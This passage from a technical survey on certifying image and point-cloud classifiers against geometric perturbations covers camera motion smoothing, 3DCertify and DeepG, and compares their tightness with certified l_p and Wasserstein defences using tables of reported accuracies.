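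Time-outs can also make the certified share understate robustness. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 6% of images for yaw and timed out on 50%, so the true share could be as high as 56%. On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell as the range widened, from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the parameter range as the usual remedy but appear to have verified each range in one piece. Splitting could raise the shares, as it did for flat rotation, but computing the pixel bounds already took about half an hour per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop.

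A certificate for yaw or pitch applies only partly to a real camera, because turning the camera brings new objects in at the edge of the frame, while the threat model fills that space with padding. For translations, the flat-ground assumption suits a road marking but not a photograph of a horse.

### Voting over camera positions

Scenes with depth require a three-dimensional model. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a point cloud, which is a list of coloured points in space. They draw the view from any position by projecting all the points and giving each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it. This handles occlusion if the cloud is dense and covers every surface that could come into view. The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that a surface's colour doesn't depend on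 the viewing angle, which excludes reflections.

The classifier takes a vote over views from randomly displaced cameras. For movement along one axis, or rotation about one, two successive displacements equal a single displacement by their sum, so the usual Gaussian certified radius applies, measured in metres or degrees. Each view comes directly from the scene rather than from an earlier image, which avoids the interpolation error that invalidates this argument for rotated images.

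The theorem also covers combined movements, but adding up the displacements then requires measuring them along fixed directions in the room, because the camera's own "forward" direction changes when it turns. The experiments test only one axis at a time, which avoids this issue.

The test scenes come from MetaRoom, a simulated room with one of 20 objects on a table. With 1,000 random camera positions per image and 99% confidence, a ResNet-50 classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.7% for movements of up to 10 cm toward or away from the object. Certified accuracy was 96.7% for yaw of up to 2.5° and 70.8% for sideways movement of up to 5 cm. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 images, which would give the 81.7% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 88%.

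A robot without a model of the room would have to physically move its camera to collect the votes. Hu, Liu and colleagues tried this on a robot arm, with ten camera positions per vote. Accuracy under small displacements rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points on 114 test views, a gain of at most four views. They measured this accuracy by testing ten displacements per axis and provided no certificates.

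### Fewer views, more assumptions

A follow-up by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, returns to Gaussian noise on the pixels and samples views only at evenly spaced camera positions. Like TSS, it certifies an l_2 ball around each sampled view and proves that the balls cover all the views in between.

A pixel keeps its colour until a different scene point becomes the nearest one projected onto it. If neighbouring camera positions are close enough together, each pixel switches at most once between them, so every pixel in an intermediate view has the same colour as in one of the two neighbouring views. If those views are an l_2 distance D apart, the squared distances from the intermediate view to the two add up to D². One of them is therefore at most D/√2 away, and the proof succeeds if D/√2 is smaller than the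 certified l_2 radius.

For movements of up to 10 mm along the line of sight, the method needed 3,500 views, while camera motion smoothing used 10,000. It certified 39.2% of images after a denoising network had cleaned the noisy copies, compared with 49.1% for camera motion smoothing. The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" is the ratio of these two figures. The method reduces only the work of drawing views, because each of the 3,500 views needs its own vote over noisy copies.

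One variant needs a point cloud from a single viewpoint, which a depth camera can supply. It assumes that wherever the camera goes, every unseen point lies behind some known point that appears within δ pixels of it. The formula for the spacing subtracts 2δ from the distance a point travels while it stays within one pixel. That distance is at most one pixel, so δ must be below one half. The assumption therefore excludes the strip of wall that comes into view from behind the post.

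Deterministic proofs for scenes with depth have covered much smaller movements. A 2023 workshop paper, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, extends ordinary network verifiers to camera motion, again with a dense point cloud. The verification competition adopted a simplified version as a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe its images as 32 × 56 pixels and its typical camera movements as 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. The benchmark also gives each pixel a separate range of values, which makes the proof harder. The smoothing certificates cover distances 10,000 times as large, but they apply to a smoothed classifier and hold only with high confidence.

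### Rotating the points themselves

Some networks, especially those that process laser scans, take the point cloud itself as input. Rotating a cloud is simpler than rotating a picture because the new coordinates are just numbers, and nothing has to fit them back onto a pixel grid. A point (x, y, z) turned by θ about the vertical axis moves to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z).

These functions are smooth, without the kinks that bilinear interpolation creates. Turning the cloud back by θ also restores it exactly, apart from rounding.

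*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. It approximates each coordinate, as a function of the transformation parameter, by the tangent line at the middle of the parameter range and bounds the error with interval arithmetic. For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotation angles within 1° of zero, the first coordinate stays within 0.00016 of the line 1 − θ, with θ in radians. For angles within 90° of zero, the error bounds are −2.47 and 1.23, which are too loose to be useful, so 3DCertify splits the range into pieces of 2°.

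The tangent method needs no sampling and no search for violations. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG to point clouds and found that it certified nearly the same objects as the tangent method. For a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation, DeepG took 65 seconds to compute the bounds, while the tangent method took 0.065 seconds.

The network itself is harder to bound. 3DCertify verifies PointNet, which processes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all points, so that the order of the points doesn't matter. DeepPoly bounds such a maximum from above by a constant, which doesn't vary with the inputs. Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25, and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly bounds their maximum by 1, while 3DCertify uses 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which is never higher than 1. Computing these bounds for thousands of points at once would take too long, so 3DCertify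 takes the maximum in groups of up to ten and then combines the groups.

Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects with 64 points each, of which the network classified 92 correctly.

| Rotation | Interval bounds | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| One axis, up to 60° each way | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Two axes, up to 10° each way | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| Three axes, up to 5° each way | 0% | 58.7% |

These are percentages of the correctly classified objects, so the 95.7% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 88%. The single axis is vertical, and the standard data preparation already rotates each object randomly about it. Larger point clouds are harder to certify. For rotations of up to 3° without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024.

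Exact composition also suits randomized smoothing. TPC, a 2022 method by Chu, Li and Li, uses randomized smoothing for point clouds, so its guarantees are probabilistic. For rotation about a fixed axis, the angles add exactly and the Gaussian radius needs no allowance for interpolation error.

Both approaches assume that the same points rotate together as a rigid set. This assumption suits point clouds sampled from complete computer models, like those in the 3DCertify tests. A laser scanner records only the surfaces that face it, so turning a real object replaces some of the points with new ones, and a proof for the rotated cloud doesn't cover the new scan.

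### Steering, runways and simulated controllers

Yang and colleagues bounded the steering angle that their driving network predicts when its camera image is rotated by up to 2°. With certified geometric training, the largest error those bounds allowed averaged 8.05°. By the homography formula, rotating the image has the same effect as rolling the camera about its line of sight, whatever the road looks like, except that the rotated image has black corners. The proof doesn't cover pitch, yaw or a car that has drifted sideways, and it applies to each image separately, so it gives no guarantee about the car's path.

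Durand and colleagues applied a verifier to a network that decides whether a runway is visible, so that a pilot can continue or abandon the approach. The network doesn't locate the runway, it works on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and the dataset leaves out the difficult cases, runways between 1 and 25 pixels in size. Even with these simplifications, the verifier certified only 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

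The 16% is surprisingly low, since the shear formula bounds the image shift at 0.016 pixels when a camera 100 m above flat ground moves 10 cm sideways. Slack in the proof may explain part of the shortfall. In the benchmark runs, the tolerance of the violation search could widen each pixel bound by about 0.01. If the runway test used the same setting, the network, which had no robust training, also had to withstand something like an l_∞ change of 2.5/255.

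A controller raises a further problem, because each action changes the next picture. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, follow this loop for three simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their method starts from a range of possible states and repeats four steps:

1. Translate the range of states into a range of movements for each object in the picture. In a two-link arm, for example, the second link turns by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first.
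2. Use DeepG to bound the pixels of each object, and of a mask that marks where the object is.
3. Layer the objects over the background. With one object, each pixel equals mask × object + (1 − mask) × background, and linear relaxation bounds the products.
4. Carry the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible next state.

The boxes stayed informative for several time steps, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels and six-layer controllers. Computing the picture bounds at that size took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. Each step starts from the whole previous box, including states that the system can't reach, so the boxes grow looser over time. They were loosest for the second link of the two-link arm.

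The proof requires exact equations of motion, a known rule for rendering each state as an image, and a scene that can be separated into objects. A simulator provides all three. Estornell and colleagues say that applying the proof to a real robot would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality.

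## How tight the certificates are, compared with certified l_p defences

A certificate is tight if it covers almost the full range of perturbations to which the classifier is actually robust. The proofs for rotations, warps and Wasserstein balls adapt l_p methods, and most add an approximation of their own, which could easily make them looser. The best certificates for single rotations still leave about as few images undecided as the leading l_∞ defences do. Certificates for combined transformations are much looser on networks without special training, and Wasserstein certificates are the loosest of all.

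### Three sources of looseness

A proof may cover more images than the threat model contains. The rotated versions of an image form a curve, and DeepG encloses that curve in a polytope, which also contains images that no rotation can produce. If the network misclassifies one of those extra images, the proof fails even if the network classifies every rotated version correctly. An l_∞ ball is already a box, so l_∞ verifiers can represent it without adding extra images.

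A proof may also overestimate how much the network's scores can change. Linear relaxation does so at every ReLU whose input can take either sign. A large family of l_2 defences instead uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the list of scores can change, in l_2 norm, per unit of l_2 change in the picture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certified radius as

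(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2 × L).

This takes a single pass through the network. But L is unknown for an ordinary network, and the usual substitute is the product of the separate layers' constants. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so L is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 2 × 2 = 4 and the certified radius is four times too small. Networks built for this kind of certificate avoid the problem by using linear layers that preserve l_2 distances. Even then, as Brau and colleagues explain, the radius is smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary wherever the scores change more slowly than L allows.

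Randomized smoothing needs no bound on the network, but its radius has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced the same votes. With 90% of the vote for the top label, the Gaussian radius is 1.28σ, which is exact if the base classifier's decision boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Suppose instead that a base classifier for 32 × 32 colour pictures returns the right label whenever the noisy copy lies within some fixed distance of the original, and that 90% of copies do. Noise in 3,072 dimensions has almost the same length every time, and an attack in one direction adds little to that length. The certified radius is still 1.28σ because the vote share is the same, but the attacker would have to move the picture by about 10σ to flip the majority, which is about eight times as far.

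| Method | Covers extra pictures | Bounds the network loosely | Allows for every classifier with the same votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ ball, bound propagation | No | Yes | No |
| l_2 ball, Lipschitz network | No | Yes | No |
| l_2 ball, Gaussian smoothing | No | No | Yes |
| DeepG, Super-DeepG, fast intervals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Piecewise-linear bounds, exact verifier | Yes | No | No |
| Free warps of greyscale images, no smoothness bound, exact verifier | No | No | No |
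| Flow plans with a linear-bound verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein smoothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| TSS, for rotation and scaling | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeformRS | No | No | Yes |

The main source of looseness depends on the task. For small rotations with scaling, Balunović and colleagues eliminated almost all certification failures by tightening only the pixel bounds, so most of those failures came from the extra images that the looser bounds had allowed. For small CIFAR-10 rotations with shearing, the network bounds were the bigger problem, since using an exact verifier helped far more than adding a second line to each pixel bound.

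### What l_p defences certify now

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the highest certified l_∞ accuracy for ReLU networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They train a teacher network on attacked images, then train a second network to give the teacher's answers even under attack, with a loss term that keeps the second network's interval bounds tight. SortNet, an older design whose layers limit changes in the l_∞ norm, still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

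For l_2, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters. The networks' linear layers preserve l_2 distances exactly. The networks combine information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the features by one position. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves all l_2 distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

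The smoothing figures for MNIST in the table come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), and those for the photographs come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

| Norm | Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | MNIST | 0.3 | 93.98% | Certified training |
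| l_∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% | Certified training |
| l_∞ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% | Certified training |
| l_∞ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.39% | SortNet |
| l_∞ | Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 28.19% | Certified training |
| l_2 | MNIST | 1.25 | 92.0% | Smoothing |
| l_2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 81.7% | Lipschitz network |
| l_2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 55.8% | Lipschitz network |
| l_2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% | Smoothing |
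| l_2 | ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 41.2% | Lipschitz network |
| l_2 | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | Lipschitz network |
| l_2 | ImageNet | 1.5 | 32.7% | Smoothing |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more photographs at radius 1.5 than the Lipschitz network does at radius 1, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. The same trade-off appears in the geometric results, where only smoothing has certified rotations of full-size ImageNet photographs.

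A radius in one norm is a poor guide to a radius in another. The l_2 size of a one-degree rotation depends on the image's size, contrast and edge positions, so degrees can't be converted to l_2 units at a fixed rate. A W1 radius also depends on the image's total intensity. Ranking 30° against 8/255 or 0.0132 is therefore meaningless, but two other comparisons do work across threat models: how many images a proof leaves undecided, and whether a certificate for one threat model covers another.

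### Images neither certified nor successfully attacked

Of the images a network classifies correctly, some have a certificate, some are misclassified under attack, and the rest are undecided. The undecided share has no units, so it can be compared between a rotation and an l_∞ ball.

Melis and colleagues report both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The last column below shows the difference between the two divided by ordinary accuracy, to match how DeepG's results are usually stated.

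| l_∞ ball | Correct under attack | Certified | Undecided, share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 1.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 7.4% |

The following shares come from DeepG's own tests. The tests include Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. "Lighting" means a change in both contrast and brightness.

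| Transformation | Parameters | Attacked | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 1 | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 1 | 0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 20% | 1 | 11.2% | 70.8% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, translation 2 pixels | 2 | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 2 | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation 10°, lighting | 3 | 3.6% | 71.4% | 25.0% |
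| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3 | 3.5% | 56.6% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, lighting | 4 | 3.8% | 54.4% | 41.8% |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, lighting | 4 | 0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, lighting | 5 | 0% | 72.0% | 28.0% |

The 1.4% for CIFAR-10 rotation is as good as the best l_∞ figure on that dataset, but it is only one image out of 74, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%. The l_∞ shares come from whole validation sets and have almost no sampling error. For MNIST rotation, the 12.2% disappeared in a later test that used one-degree pieces.

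DeepG's attack, which tried 100 random transformations per image, was also much weaker than AutoAttack. A hundred samples cover a single range of angles well, but with four parameters they amount to only about three values for each. A better attack might therefore break some of the 66% of images left undecided in the worst row, so the true undecided share may be smaller.

Training affects the gap more than the attack does. On CIFAR-10, the teacher networks of Melis and colleagues resist attack better than the certified networks do. At 2/255, 72.41% of images survive AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true certifiable share of up to 26%, so at least 46% of all images are probably undecided. The small l_∞ gaps come from training networks to be easy to verify, which lowers accuracy. At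 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69% for the certified network. A small gap shows that a proof is tight, but the network may still be poor, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has no undecided images.

Balunović and colleagues found a similar gap between robustness and provable robustness. For two-pixel translations on MNIST, training on shifted digits cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 4%, but the share of images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified rose from 36% to 49.5%. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise reduced that share to 22%.

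None of the DeepG networks in the table were trained against a geometric verifier's bounds. With Yang and colleagues' certified geometric training, at most 6.6% of the correctly classified digits can be undecided for the worst MNIST combination, regardless of any attack's results. The same training helped less on CIFAR-10, where the upper limit is 41% for the combination with lighting changes, although a good attack might succeed on many of those images.

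Yang and colleagues also quote earlier l_∞ results for the same two network designs on Tiny ImageNet, which allow a fairer comparison. On the larger design, training and verification for l_∞ changes of 1/255 gave 27.8% ordinary and 15.9% certified accuracy, so 57% of the correct answers had a certificate. In their own results, the share is 54% for rotations of up to 5°, 64% for scaling and 72% for shearing. So when each defence is trained for its own threat, geometric certificates do about as well as l_∞ ones, at least for transformations with one parameter and a small range.

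The l_2 results allow only a rough comparison, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson don't report accuracy under attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, so at most 12% of the correct answers are undecided. At radius 0.42 this upper bound is 40%, which is too loose to be informative. TSS tested smoothing over rotations on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For rotations of up to 30°, it left 5.8% of all the CIFAR-10 images tested and 7.4% of all the ImageNet images undecided. Those gaps are wider than the best l_∞ gaps, but they are for a large range of angles.

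Wasserstein smoothing gives far looser certificates. At its best noise level on MNIST, the number of samples limits the certified W1 radius to 0.0203. The median certified radius was 0.0132, and the median radius withstood under attack was about a hundred times that. At radius 0.1, therefore, at least half of the digits survived the attack, but none had a certificate. The test by Levine and Feizi slightly favoured the attacker, because it retested the randomized classifier at every step and stopped at the first wrong answer, but the attack itself was weak.

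### Does one certificate cover another threat?

If an l_2 ball around an image contains all its rotations of up to one degree, an l_2 certificate of that radius also certifies those rotations. Three simple images give a rough idea of the radius needed. The first is a 28 × 28 black image with a white bar 4 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, roughly like a handwritten "one". The other two are colour images of 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels. Each contains a square that is half as wide as the image and differs from the background by half the brightness range in every channel. All three are rotated using bilinear interpolation.

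| Picture | Change | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White bar, 28 × 28 | Shift by 1 pixel | 6.3 | 1 |
| | Rotation by 1° | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Square, 32 × 32 | Shift by 1 pixel | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| | Rotation by 1° | 0.54 | 0.065 (17/255) |
| Square, 224 × 224 | Shift by 1 pixel | 13 | 0.5 |
| | Rotation by 1° | 10 | 0.48 |

Shifting the bar changes the image by √40 ≈ 6.3 in l_2 norm, because 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black. Real digits have softer edges, but this size is realistic, since MNIST digits shifted by 1.4 pixels differ from the originals by 5.2 on average.

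On MNIST, current l_p certificates cover some useful rotations and shifts. An l_∞ radius of 0.3 contains every rotation of the bar up to 1.8°, and an l_2 radius of 1.25 contains those up to 2°. The same certificates cover shifts of 0.3 and 0.2 pixels, respectively. No l_2 certificate in the table comes close to covering a one-pixel shift. Even the average radius of 2.886 that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports at its highest noise level is less than half the radius required. Dedicated methods certify much larger changes. Yang and colleagues certified 94.2% of digits for rotations of up to 30° and 89.8% for shifts of up to two pixels.

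The gap between the rotations that l_p certificates cover and those that geometric methods certify grows with image size. At 32 × 32, an l_∞ radius of 8/255 covers half a degree of rotation and an l_2 radius of 0.75 covers 1.4°, while geometric methods certify 10° for well over half of CIFAR-10 images. At 224 × 224, an l_2 radius of 1.5 covers about 0.15°, and smoothing certifies 32.7% of ImageNet photographs at that radius. TSS certified 30° of rotation for a similar share, 30.4%.

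An l_∞ certificate also covers small free warps. If every pixel takes its value from a point at most δ away both horizontally and vertically, bilinear interpolation leaves a weight of at least (1 − δ)² on the pixel's old value, so the pixel changes by at most 1 − (1 − δ)². This bound equals 0.3 when δ = 0.16, so the l_∞ certificates of radius 0.3 for 93.98% of MNIST digits also cover every warp of up to 0.16 pixels, however rough. The dedicated verifier certified warps of up to 0.4 pixels for 89% of the correctly classified digits in a sample of 100.

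Wasserstein certificates look weak in this comparison. For shifts of up to one pixel, the W1 distance equals the size of the shift in pixels, so the median certified radius of 0.0132 covers shifts of about 0.013 pixels. The l_∞ certificate covers shifts more than 20 times as large.

### Converting l_p certificates to W1

The weakness goes further, because ordinary l_p certificates now nearly match the dedicated Wasserstein ones on their own threat model. Let S be the sum of all a picture's pixel values. A W1 perturbation of radius ρ that keeps S fixed moves at most ρS of intensity between pixels. The decreases and the increases each add up to at most ρS, so the l_2 change is at most √2 × ρS. An l_2 certificate of radius r therefore covers a W1 radius of

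r/(√2 × S).

An average MNIST digit has S of about 100, and an average CIFAR-10 photograph about 1,450. On MNIST, l_2 smoothing certifies 92.0% of digits at an l_2 radius of 1.25, which covers a W1 radius of 0.0088. Wasserstein smoothing certifies half of the digits at a W1 radius of 0.0132. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network certifies 55.8% of images with certainty at an l_2 radius of 0.42, which covers a W1 radius of 0.00021. Wasserstein smoothing certifies half of the images at 0.000223, with 95% confidence for each image. Both conversions use the average S, and the same l_2 certificate gives a brighter image a smaller W1 radius.

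When Levine and Feizi compared flow noise with pixel noise on MNIST, using similar networks and the same formula, flow noise gave twice the radius, so flows of pixel mass aren't necessarily the wrong tool. Since then, l_p defences have gained from better training and larger networks, while Wasserstein defences have hardly changed. Among l_p norms, a defence designed for the target norm usually still does better than a certificate converted from another norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that converted l_2 certificates once gave the best results for l_∞. But the Lipschitz network's l_2 radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 converts to an l_∞ radius of 1.95/255, where it certifies 55.8%, while training directly for l_∞ gives 65.08% at 2/255.

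A certificate against rotations, warps or Wasserstein perturbations doesn't imply one against l_p perturbations. The rotations of an image form a curve, which contains no l_p ball, however small, so a certificate for 30° of rotation doesn't rule out an attack that changes one pixel by one brightness step. Wasserstein balls contain no l_p ball because they exclude any change in total brightness, and sets of warps contain none because a warp can't alter the inside of an evenly coloured area.

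### Do few parameters make a proof tight?

A rotation has one parameter and an l_∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, which suggests that rotation should be easier to certify, but parameter ranges and training also matter. DeepG left 1.4% to 18% of images undecided with one parameter and 22% to 66% with two or more. However, a combination of five parameters left fewer images undecided than one of four, because its ranges were smaller, and better training removed most of the gap for the four-parameter combination.

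Having only one perturbation parameter doesn't guarantee a tight certificate, either. Durand and colleagues, who apparently verified each range without splitting it, certified only 25% of MNIST digits when the camera could turn sideways by up to 5°. The verifier was exact and never timed out in this test, so each failure came from a real misclassification or from images that the pixel bounds allow but the camera movement can't produce.

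Certification against free warps can be exact, even though a warp of an MNIST digit has 1,568 parameters. Without a smoothness bound, the possible greyscale images fill a box exactly, and on one small network an exact verifier settled every image in the sample. Adding a smoothness bound makes the set of possible images smaller, but the proof is then no longer exact.

For deterministic methods, tightness depends on how well the verifier's shapes fit the set of altered images. Having few perturbation parameters helps because the verifier can then cut the set into pieces that fit well without too much computation.

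Smoothing benefits more directly. Suppose a base classifier is right for all angles up to some limit on either side of upright, and 90% of the random angles fall within that limit. The majority vote changes after a rotation of 1.64σ, and the certified radius is 1.28σ, so the certificate covers 78% of that rotation. In the earlier example with noise on 3,072 pixel values, the figure was about 13%. With a single parameter, the worst-case classifier in the proof is similar to a real one, which fails beyond a certain angle. TSS loses this advantage for rotation because it adds its noise to the pixels to avoid rotating an image twice.
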